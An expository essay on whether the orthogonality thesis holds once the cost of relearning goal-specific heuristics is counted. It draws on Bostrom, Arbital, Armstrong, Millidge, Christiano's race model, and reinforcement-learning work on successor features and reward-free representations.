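# Can one learning algorithm serve any goal? Relearning heuristics for each new objective and the orthogonality thesis

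## The objection from specialised heuristics and the reply from learning

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) described it in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats intelligence and final goals as independent axes, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples, an artificial mind might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as it can. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and doesn't include wisdom about which ends are worth having.

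Many arguments about AI risk assume the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, nobody can rely on a very intelligent machine to acquire decent goals simply by being intelligent. Some critics reject the thesis because they think a mind that truly understood what is right would be moved to do it. Another objection, from computer science, is that solving hard problems efficiently takes rules of thumb fitted to the problem, so a mind that is brilliant at pursuing one goal might be helpless at pursuing another. Defenders can reply that the general ability is learning new rules of thumb, and the dispute is then about how many resources that learning takes.

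### The weak and strong forms

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also meant the thesis as a claim about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine the goal they intended.

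Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edited, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that is highly intelligent and pursues that goal. In the strong form, such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and it need not be twisted, wasteful or blind to its own nature. On this view, the only difficulty in being a paperclip maximiser is working out which courses of action lead to many paperclips.

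The article supports the strong form with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered an enormous fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that simply wants paperclips faces the same practical question as the people who want the money, so it should be able to answer that question at least as well. The word "tractable" rules out impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

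Both forms are claims that at least one suitable agent exists. Neither implies that every agent design suits every goal. Arbital gives the counterexample of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can only care about its own sensory input and would be hard to rework into an agent that cares about diamonds in the world.

### A planner that takes any objective

Much of the thesis's plausibility comes from a simple picture of an agent as an objective that scores plans and a search procedure that looks for plans that score well. Bostrom relied on this picture when he wrote that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal".

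The picture can be stated mathematically. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) defines a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R, a way of scoring what happens, and returns a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation, so that p(R) = π. Given a different reward function R′, the same planner returns a different policy π′. On this view, p contains the agent's intelligence and R its wants, and one can change either without changing the other.

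Arbital points out that researchers can write down exact formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, and that these formulas leave the choice of goal entirely free. But a function specifies only which output goes with each input, not how long the output takes to compute, so a function can count as a planner even if computing its output would take longer than the age of the universe.

Checking every possible plan quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer. An agent with 30 options at every step has 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible 10-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans per second would need almost 19 years to check them all. For 12-step plans, it would need about 17,000 years.

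Those numbers are small by the standards of board games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 and lasts about 150. The number of possible move sequences therefore has 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go.

Search programs get around this with heuristics, which are rules or learned estimates for choosing which options to examine first and which to skip. A heuristic can make the search narrower. If it picks out the best 3 of the 30 options at each of the 10 steps, 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences remain. It can also make the search shallower by estimating how promising a half-finished plan is, so the program doesn't have to follow the plan to the end. Stopping after four steps leaves 81 sequences. However, a bad heuristic can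 discard the right answer. For a textbook puzzle with solutions 14 moves deep, the lecture slides *Effective Branching Factor* list 3,473,941 positions for a blind search, 539 with one heuristic and 113 with a better one.

### The objection

The Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square, illustrates where good heuristics come from and what happens to them when the goal changes. In *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, Felner, Korf and Hanan (2011) ran one search algorithm on a thousand random puzzles and varied only the heuristic, which estimates how many moves remain.

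The simplest estimate adds up how many squares each tile is from its place in the target arrangement, and it works for any target. With it, the search algorithm generated 401,189,630 positions per puzzle on average and took 53 seconds. The best estimate came from a large table. Before solving any puzzles, the researchers searched backward from the target arrangement and recorded how many moves groups of seven and eight tiles needed to reach their target places from every configuration. With the table, the same algorithm generated 36,710 positions and took 0.028 seconds.

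The table made the program almost two thousand times faster, but it only works for one target. If the finished puzzle should have its empty square near the middle of the frame instead of in the corner, the stored numbers are distances to the wrong target. The search algorithm will still accept the new target, but it has to use the crude estimate until someone computes another table.

The objection to the orthogonality thesis generalises from cases like this. Blind search is hopeless on any problem of realistic size, so most of a capable agent's capability must come from heuristics, and good heuristics depend on the objective. Suppose the board and rules of chess stay the same, but the player is now scored on losing all of its pieces as fast as possible. An estimate that gives the queen a high value now steers the search toward the wrong moves. A searcher that is efficient for one goal may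 therefore be useless for another, and an agent given a new objective is still a planner in the formal sense but has lost most of what made it intelligent. If that is right, it is not obvious that an agent's intelligence can stay the same while its goal varies.

A recent version of the argument comes from a debate about artificial general intelligence, not about orthogonality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no single learning or optimisation method is best for every problem. An algorithm does well by fitting its target problem. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each. They think humans are specialised too, and that Magnus Carlsen looks good at chess only compared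 with other humans, who are bad at it.

### The reply

The reply from learning is that, although heuristics are specialised, a fixed learning algorithm can produce new ones for each new objective. In the Fifteen Puzzle, for example, the backward search that fills the table works for any target arrangement, even though the finished table does not. This generality is meta-level because it belongs to the procedure that produces the heuristics rather than to any one set of them.

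Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a version of the reply in December 2025, after Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had called general intelligence an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the architecture is general because it is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", as well as enough data.

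The reply from learning depends heavily on the word "enough". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, whatever they could learn in principle. But the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, because Goldfeder and colleagues also want the field to judge a system by what it can learn to do rather than by what it can do without further learning. They propose measuring how fast it adapts to a new task.

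### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most of the evidence on this question comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning uses only a few terms, and the game of Go illustrates nearly all of them.

A state is a situation, such as a position on a Go board. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as play a legal move. A transition function gives the state that follows from each action. The reward is the score. AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, received +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and nothing before the end. A policy maps states to actions. A value function estimates how much future reward follows from a state, which in Go amounts to how likely the player is to win from there.

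The last item is the world model, which represents what a system's actions lead to, whatever its goal. In Go, the rules provide a perfect one. A kitchen robot has to learn its own, and *General agents need world models* reports that agents need increasingly accurate world models as their goals become more complex.

Only some of these parts depend on the objective. The standard formal definition, as in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), lists the transition probabilities separately from the reward function, so the facts about what leads to what stay the same when the reward changes. A value function incorporates the reward, and a good policy also depends on it because the best move depends on what the player is trying to achieve.

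AlphaGo's two main heuristics were a learned policy, which narrowed the search to a few plausible moves, and a learned value function, which let the program judge a position without playing the game out. The policy network first learned to imitate human moves in 30 million positions. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusted the copy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make winning more likely. The value function was trained on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. The adjustment rule isn't specific to Go. Someone who wanted a chess player could in principle change the rules and the reward, start again and let the same procedure find chess heuristics. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is the standard example of a program that did this.

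The program's weights change during training. Afterwards the developers can freeze them, and the program still plays at full strength but no longer learns. *Reframing Superintelligence* objects that the usual definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, although digital systems can use a skill without improving it. This distinction matters because the reply attributes the generality to the training procedure, while the frozen program does the playing.

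### Amortisation, and three kinds of cost

All this relies on amortisation, which means doing computation once, in training, so that each later decision needs less of it. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from an image-modelling system. Solving a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network predicted solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. If training such a network took a day on the same machine, it would start to save time overall after about 10,800 batches. Someone with only three batches to solve would do much better to solve them from scratch.

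Amos also makes a distinction relevant to the planner picture, between fully amortised and semi-amortised models. A fully amortised model maps a situation directly to an answer, without using the objective after training. Most learned policies are of this kind. They can't simply be given a new objective, because the old one is built into their weights. A semi-amortised model keeps some access to the objective and improves its answer by evaluating it against that objective, which takes more computation per decision.

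Amortisation makes it easy to misjudge what a skill costs, since the cheap part is the part that people see. For a system that has to make n decisions in pursuit of a new objective, the total bill is roughly

total cost = E + R + n × c

where E is the engineering cost, R is the retraining cost and c is the cost of running the finished system for one decision.

The amount of retraining is the computation, experience and time that the system needs to reach a stated level of skill at the new objective. The level has to be stated because becoming a world champion at chess takes far more than becoming a passable player. For AlphaGo, the experience included those tens of millions of positions.

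The easiest requirement to overlook is the engineering work that people or automated tools must do before learning on the new objective can start or succeed. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions by a formula with learned weights, but Grosse and Ba note in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22* that its designers carefully crafted the features. None of those features would have helped it play Go. A learning algorithm that needs months of expert preparation for every new objective is much less general than one that needs only the rules and a score.

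A system still needs computation to act after it has finished learning. AlphaGo searched at every move, and in its tournament against other programs it took about five seconds per move on 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. Its training had made that search practical, because one call to the value network was nearly as accurate as playing many games out with the trained policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

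## Arguments about whether relearning costs count against orthogonality

An agent that takes up a new objective has to learn new heuristics. Whether this relearning counts against the orthogonality thesis depends on the form of the thesis. Defenders have mostly argued for the weak form, which says that a capable agent is possible for each goal. Relearning is mostly relevant to the strong form, which says that an unusual goal brings no extra difficulty of its own.

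### Armstrong's argument from existence

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong gave a detailed early defence of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations with limited knowledge and resources. He makes much the same exceptions as Bostrom, for goals that are too complex to handle or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The paper sets aside whether intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", so it does not try to show that a running agent could exchange one goal for another.

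The argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that would collect about as much reward as any agent could, whatever the reward is for, but that no computer could run. If a super-agent like this had some goal G and had to design a smaller agent that could run in our world and achieve G, it would design the most effective one possible. The super-agent doesn't have to be possible. If it would succeed in the thought experiment, a suitable design exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

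Someone who denies the thesis must therefore believe, according to Armstrong, that for some goal G:

- no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist;
- a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources;
- a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself;
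- any alien society would fail in the same ways;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G;
- no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are. Only the claim about reinforcement learning bears on retraining. It covers every pattern of training, so a single successful run would refute it, however long the run took. But an opponent who thinks that an agent for G would take a thousand times more training than one for chess does not need to make that claim.

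In the earlier formula, E + R + n × c, the super-agent does the engineering (E) and retraining (R), then hands over a finished agent with its heuristics already installed. For the Fifteen Puzzle, that agent would include the right table for the new target. This answers a crude version of the objection, that an agent for G must be slow because other agents' heuristics don't suit G, but it does so by not counting E and R.

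The most effective agent for a goal G may also not be very effective. The super-agent picks the design that best achieves G with a fixed amount of memory and computation, but the thought experiment doesn't show that this design achieves G well. If G has no good heuristics small enough to fit in memory, the best possible agent may do little better than blind search. Arbital gives an extreme case, the goal of making a certain cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible, and excludes it as intractable. For less extreme goals, concluding that the best agent is efficient requires the further premise that compact heuristics for the goal exist.

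Armstrong has some evidence for that premise from human behavior. Motivated societies achieve many different things, and a person threatened with a gun will work hard at almost any task, although the threat hasn't changed their intelligence. This is good evidence that the same abilities can serve very different ends. However, an accountant forced at gunpoint to play a violin concerto would still need years of practice to play it decently.

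Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must think nobody could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If somebody could, a human-level AI with goal G could consult it and choose the action that best served G. But with 6 × 10¹⁴ possible ten-step plans, the human-level AI needs some way to decide which plans to ask about. If the Oracle chooses the plans, the Oracle needs heuristics for G. Armstrong concludes that a denier must believe nobody can repurpose a superintelligence's planning abilities, but the objection from heuristics is compatible with repurposing them if the system relearns heuristics for the new goal.

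### Orthogonality in design and at runtime

Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) is about the resources a single agent would need to switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge calls this orthogonality at runtime and distinguishes it from orthogonality in design, which means that someone could construct an agent for any goal.

Millidge describes a perfectly flexible agent as one that keeps its world model, planner and reward function separate, so anyone can swap the reward function without changing the rest. Engineers usually give up this flexibility and use an amortised policy or value function, which needs less computation for each decision but may perform very badly under another reward.

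The specialisation can extend beyond the policy, because some systems have no separate world model. Millidge's example is the original deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The network learns only what helps with the reward it was trained on. If an object's colour never affected the score, training does not push the network to represent colour, and nobody can extract that information later for an objective that depends on it.

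A fully flexible agent must therefore learn and store facts that don't matter now, and forgo shortcuts that work only for its current goal. Millidge considers this a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem and pictures a trade-off curve with fully separated designs at one end. If flexibility reduces efficiency only slightly at the level of capability that near-term systems reach, a few general systems may do most of the work, but if the loss is large, there may be a very large number of specialists. Millidge calls the slope of that curve the important question but does not estimate it.

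Several readers objected to the word "orthogonality". One had always taken orthogonality in design to be the core of the thesis, and Millidge conceded the point, moved the distinction out of a footnote and suggested "well factoredness" as a name for the runtime property. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page about the post, a commenter observed that the familiar thesis has its quantifiers the other way around. Written out, the two claims are:

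design: for every goal G, there is an agent A such that A pursues G well

runtime: there is an agent A such that, for every goal G, A pursues G well when given it

The runtime claim implies the design claim, but not the reverse. If each goal had its own superb specialist, and none could do another's job, only the design claim would be true.

The reply from learning holds that a single learning procedure L can, for every goal G, produce an agent that pursues G well, given enough resources. If so, orthogonality in design follows, but orthogonality at runtime follows only if the running agent contains L and has the resources to use it.

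Some people who disliked Millidge's terminology accepted the substance. A commenter on a LessWrong link to the post expected that two agents with equal computing power but different goals would end up with different knowledge, one better at metallurgy and the other at prime numbers. Yet knowledge is supposed to be the part of an agent that doesn't depend on its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects separating intelligence from values as unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Both arguments are reasons to doubt that agents have interchangeable parts. But agents that know different things can be equally intelligent, and anyone objecting to orthogonality in design would have to show that one of the two agents was less intelligent than the other.

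However, another participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion called the design claim trivially true, because it requires only that such an agent be physically possible. Anton Geraschenko (2016) had already complained that people defend the thesis in a form that is "true-but-useless" and then rely on one that is "useful-but-implausible". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise criticises moving from theoretical possibility to the claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. A version of the thesis worth arguing about has to specify how efficient the agent must be.

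### How efficient the agent must be

In the comments under Arbital's article, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to agree on how probable the orthogonality thesis was. Arbital's readers could vote on a claim's probability, and Christiano (2015) was surprised to find votes of 99% for orthogonality. He asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search with enormous computing power, or whether it also had to be efficient. If it had to be efficient, he thought 99% was "clearly crazy".

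Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and roughly as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, asymptotic equivalence, which requires the agent's relative efficiency to approach 100% as it becomes more sophisticated. If the thesis allowed agents to be only 50% as efficient, Christiano would have called it at least "very likely", but still thought a probability of 99% was far too high.

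These standards can give different results for different kinds of overhead, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an agent with an ordinary goal uses 1,000 units of resources for training and 1 unit for each decision, while an agent with an unusual goal uses 10,000 for training and the same amount for each decision. After a thousand decisions, the unusual agent is only 18% as efficient (2,000 ÷ 11,000). After a million, it is 99% as efficient, and the figure keeps rising toward 100%. An agent with even a very large one-off retraining overhead can therefore meet Christiano's standard in the long run. If the unusual goal instead increased all resource use by 3%, the agent would stay about 97% as efficient however many decisions it made, so it would pass Yudkowsky's test but fail Christiano's.

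Most of the failures Christiano had in mind were lasting. For example, useful algorithms might naturally optimise something in an agent's own sensory input, and redirecting them to the outside world would take a constant fraction of the agent's resources. A powerful agent might also have many internal processes that tend to multiply regardless of its goals, and an agent that simply wants influence could spend less effort restraining them.

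Christiano's remaining suggestion, the closest to the objection from heuristics, is that it may be impossible to aim generic medium-level behaviour at an arbitrary goal, because the behaviour must already contain some information about the goal. Suppose a system devotes one part in a billion of its storage to its goal. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to write down then needs a component of at least a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, and any smaller component has to work without the full description. AlphaGo is at the opposite extreme, since the aim of winning at Go shaped its whole value network. An agent can sometimes use a pointer to its goal instead of a full description, such as wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope. But if even the shortest pointer is longer than the simplest goals, agents with complicated goals will always do slightly more work.

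Christiano presented these as possibilities, gave no evidence that any of them holds, and would have remained unsure of the thesis even without them. Christiano also thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, which would put an AI built to serve people at a disadvantage.

### A race between unequal projects

How bad the disadvantage would be depends on what it is up against. Christiano used a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies at random, following a log-normal distribution with a spread of a factor of two, so that one standard deviation of luck doubles or halves it. If one project is handicapped so that it is only k times as efficient as the other, its chance of being ahead is

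P = Φ(log₂ k ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 is there because both projects are subject to luck.

With a 5% handicap, k is 0.95 and the chance is about 48%, the figure Christiano gave. The same formula gives about 24% for a project half as efficient and about 1% for one a tenth as efficient. Christiano added that the disadvantage grows if luck averages out over time. One way to model this is to draw each project's luck afresh in each of 16 periods and compare the averages of the logarithms.

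| Efficiency relative to the rival | Chance of being ahead after one draw | Chance of being ahead over 16 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 42% |
| 50% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | practically zero |

A handicap would also matter more with more competitors and less with wider variation in luck. Combining the model with other considerations, Christiano guessed that a 5% handicap would cause a loss of perhaps tenths of a percent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic". A bigger worry was that people might argue loosely that one approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective, a millionfold gap that no plausible amount of luck could make up.

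### The level of the cost and its variation

Only the ratio between the two efficiencies appears in the formula, so any cost that multiplies both projects' expenses equally cancels out. Retraining could be ruinously expensive without favouring one goal over another. For a simple illustration, let W be the cost of the work itself, and let R₁ and R₂ be the costs of training an agent for each of two goals. Assume the goals are equally difficult. Then

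efficiency of the second agent relative to the first = (R₁ + W) ÷ (R₂ + W)

Suppose W is 100. If training takes 1,000 units for either goal, the ratio is 1 and neither agent has an advantage. If training takes 10 units for the first goal and 120 for the second, the ratio is one half, and the second agent's chance in Christiano's race falls to 24%. The choice of goal matters only in the second case, even though both agents need much less retraining there. Someone who wants to use relearning costs against the strong form of the thesis therefore has to show that they differ between goals of equal difficulty, not just that they are high.

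The strong form depends on how "equal difficulty" is defined. If a goal's difficulty meant the resources the best agent for it needs, the strong form would be true by definition. Arbital's thought experiment about the aliens' paperclip reward avoids this. People who want the reward and an agent that simply wants paperclips have to discover the same heuristics, so the effort of discovering them is part of the goal's difficulty. On this definition, the objection from heuristics mostly doesn't apply to the strong form. But the strong form is then a weaker claim than it seems, because agents for one goal could still be brilliant and agents for another mediocre if good heuristics for the second are hard to find.

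Arbital also makes an argument about efficiency. As of early 2017, the most recent agent designs that leave the choice of goal free could reason about themselves, but they needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. Anyone who claims that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life would have to claim that engineers can make such procedures practical for that goal but never for making paperclips. Arbital is right that nobody has given a reason to believe this. A milder claim is harder to dismiss, namely that the shortcuts used to make these procedures practical will work better for some goals than for others. This might be true of specialised heuristics in particular.

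Even if relearning were equally slow for every goal, it would still limit how often an agent could change goals at runtime. An agent that needs a month of training for each new objective could not switch objectives every hour.

### Subgoals and feedback

The calculation so far includes learning only once per goal. That is reasonable for a fixed final goal, but the agent's subgoals change constantly. A paperclip maximiser might have to negotiate for ore, design a factory, write software and defend a lawsuit, each of which calls for different heuristics. Armstrong notes that people's instrumental goals seem far more varied than their final ones.

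This makes relearning more important to capability but less useful as an argument against orthogonality. An agent with any ambitious final goal, whether making paperclips or curing diseases, will have to learn new skills along the way. It must be able to do this with reasonable effort to be very intelligent in Armstrong's sense, because otherwise it couldn't achieve its goals in varied situations. That ability is already most of what it would need to serve a different final goal. But the subgoals that agents commonly meet may resemble one another more than they resemble some bizarre final goal. Skill at acquiring money and materials won't help much with the last step if that step is unlike anything the agent has done.

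The other complication is that learning by trial and error needs a score and many attempts. Armstrong's pairing of goals with reward signals covers "any measurable goal", and a footnote sets aside the problems of measurement. Some goals give hardly any feedback. AlphaGo's value function learned from 30 million separate games. The same number of attempts at keeping a country at peace for a century would take three billion years, and a failed attempt might make another impossible.

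An agent can partly make up for a lack of feedback by practising in a simulation, learning from past records or working on subgoals that give quicker feedback. Each of these depends on an accurate model or substitute measure. Goals differ greatly in how quickly and reliably anyone can score progress, and this seems the most likely source of large differences in relearning costs. Even so, a person paid to keep the peace for a century would get no more feedback than an agent that wanted peace for its own sake. So by Arbital's standard, the lack of feedback counts as part of the goal's difficulty.

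That comparison fails if the difficulty is in maintaining the goal. According to Arbital, Christiano gave significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. For example, an agent that retrains its own parts might be able to properly supervise only goals defined directly on its sensory data. Such an agent could check whether a camera shows paperclips much more easily than whether any exist. A person working for pay doesn't face the same problem, so this difficulty would count against the strong form. It is a separate question whether training an agent on a score makes the scored outcome its final goal.

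### Shifting values and selection pressure

Growing intelligence might also change the goal. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends an "obliqueness thesis", which holds that as intelligence grows, values neither stay independent of it nor all converge on a single point. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that learning leaves alone. A goal depends on the agent's ontology, its picture of what sorts of things exist, and a more intelligent agent will tend to revise that picture. For example, if an agent with the goal of making paperclips comes to describe the world in terms of quantum fields, it has to decide which arrangements of those fields count as paperclips. On this view, the agent has to relearn what counts as achieving its goal as well as how to achieve it.

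*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay influenced by the philosopher Nick Land, cites Taylor's argument and draws a stronger conclusion from it. The essayist grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind. But the essayist rejects the expectation that a system that reflects on itself and keeps improving would remain bound to a trivial goal left over from its training. Among agents that compete and modify themselves, the essayist expects goals that favour intelligence and keeping options open to have a Darwinian advantage.

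Part of the argument is that a paperclip maximiser needs extra computation to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and to resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptive. It must also hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly. The standard defence is that an agent can do science or gather resources for the sake of paperclips almost as well as an agent that values those things for themselves. The essayist accepts this but thinks it leaves open which kind of agent would survive repeated competition. Christiano's race gives that doubt some support, since an agent with a 50% handicap has a 24% chance after one draw but almost none after 16.

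The essayist names lock-in as the strongest counterargument. An agent with a trivial goal might need to win only once, after which it could suppress all competition. The essayist answers that permanent control would require a great deal of intelligence to repair the system, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. Even if the agent would have to stay intelligent, it could value intelligence as a means without changing its final goal.

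In the comments on the essay, a critic argued that both forms of the thesis concern what someone who deeply understands intelligence could deliberately build, in a universe without competitors if necessary. Neither form is about which minds would emerge from training or competition, and the critic thought it obvious that competition favours some goals over others. The essayist responded with a poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The poll is tiny, but it fits Geraschenko's complaint that people switch between readings of the thesis.

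The critic's reply is right about what the thesis was meant to claim, and it answers the argument from competition but not the argument from computation. Arbital explicitly says that the thesis would be contradicted if agents had special difficulty in continuing to pursue most goals. The work of keeping "paperclip" meaningful through changes in physics would be a difficulty of that kind, even for a deliberately built agent with no rivals.

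However, this maintenance overhead counts against the strong form only if it is higher for some goals than for others of equal difficulty. The essayist assumes that a goal such as increasing intelligence needs little of this maintenance. Another commenter pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, so an agent with that goal would also have to keep deciding what counts as more intelligent. The essayist lists observations that would weaken the argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in ontology, but doesn't estimate the overhead. An overhead of 5% would barely affect a single race between two projects, while one of 50% would usually decide it.

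## Theory: how much must be relearned when the reward changes

In a small enough world, we can work out exactly which parts of an agent's knowledge become useless when its goal changes. Theorists have also proved how much extra experience an agent needs to prepare for many goals at once, but only for fairly simple worlds.

### A corridor with five cells

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, but if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in cell 5 and no reward in the other cells. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces a reward's value by 10% for each step of delay.

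The value of a cell is the total discounted reward that the agent can collect from there by acting as well as possible. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In the corridor each action has only one possible result, so the sum has only one term. An agent in cell 5 can stay there by pushing against the wall, so V(5) = 1 + 0.9 × V(5), which gives V(5) = 10. Each step away from cell 5 multiplies the value by 0.9.

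Now suppose the reward moves to cell 1.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with the reward in cell 5 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9 | 10 |
| Best move | right | right | right | right | right |
| Value with the reward in cell 1 | 10 | 9 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Best move | left | left | left | left | left |

The values are now in the opposite order, and the best move has changed in every cell, even the middle one, whose value is the same as before. The transition probabilities P haven't changed.

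An agent that knows P can adapt without taking a step. It repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all five cells until it finds the best moves. This takes four sweeps if every value starts at zero and six if the agent starts with its old values. The old values take longer because they keep favoring moves toward cell 5 until repeated discounting has shrunk them enough. An agent that had stored only its values or its moves would have to explore the corridor again.

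To retrain, the agent therefore needs new experience only for facts it doesn't already know, such as where the reward is now. It also needs new computation to turn those facts into values and moves.

### Successor features

An agent can do some of that computation before it knows the reward. In 1993 Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, which records how much discounted time a policy will spend in each state. For an agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right, the entries for the five cells are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 6.561. The policy's value under any reward is the sum of each entry times the reward in that cell. With the reward in cell 5, always going right is worth 6.561.

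With the reward in cell 1, the stored numbers correctly value walking away from the reward at 1, but going left would be worth 10. The numbers describe only the policy of walking away, so they don't give the value of the policy that the new reward calls for.

André Barreto and colleagues addressed this problem in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their method predicts the discounted total of each feature in a set φ, such as "holding a cup" or "near the door", instead of the time spent in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, then the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its predicted totals. The agent stores these predictions for several policies. Given new weights w, it chooses in each state the action with the highest predicted value under any stored policy, a rule called generalised policy improvement.

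The combined rule can do better than any of the stored policies. Suppose the corridor agent has stored "always right" and "always left", and the reward moves to cell 3. Starting in cell 3, either policy collects the reward once and never returns, so each is worth 1. Under the combined rule, the agent keeps stepping out of cell 3 and immediately back in, which is worth about 5.3. No policy does better, because the agent can't stand still in the middle of the corridor.

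This is easier in the corridor than in general, because two stored policies happen to cover everything the agent might need there. Barreto and colleagues proved a more modest general result, which formalizes the idea that an agent should do well on a new task if it has seen a similar one. Someone also has to supply the features, and a kitchen robot whose features describe only cups and plates can't represent a reward for keeping quiet.

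### One representation for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for hand-picked features. Their forward-backward method trains two neural networks on records of an agent's actions and their results, without any rewards. The forward network F represents where the agent will go from a given state and action, and the backward network B represents how to reach a given state and action. Training adjusts them until F · B approximates the successor representation for each policy in a family indexed by a list of numbers z.

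When a reward arrives, the system computes

z = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over the recorded states and actions

and then takes, in each state, the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z. This requires no planning and no further training. If F and B are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

For F and B to be exact, however, z needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. The corridor has ten such pairs. A robot arm that moves continuously has infinitely many, so any real system has to make do with an approximation. Touati and Ollivier bounded the resulting loss. If the average prediction error from every starting point is at most ε, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most

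3 × ε × (largest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

No policy can collect a total reward greater than the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, and an error of 0.01 reduces the total reward by at most 3% of that maximum.

With too few dimensions, fine detail in the reward is lost. In a simple maze, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, while 75 dimensions represented the goal's location much more precisely. Any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B is treated as zero. In the video game Ms. Pacman, the best version reached chosen points on the screen about as reliably as a system trained specifically for that task. But the researchers had designed the backward network to track only the player's position. This design choice makes sense if every future reward depends on position, but it narrows the range of goals the system can serve.

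The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and nothing ensures that it will be for a given reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that whenever z has too few dimensions, there are rewards for which the predicted optimal values are wrong by arbitrarily large amounts. They also found that the training target moves as the network learns, because each policy depends on F, and F has to predict where that policy leads. In a world with only three states and three actions, the method still hadn't converged on an exact solution after 100,000 training steps.

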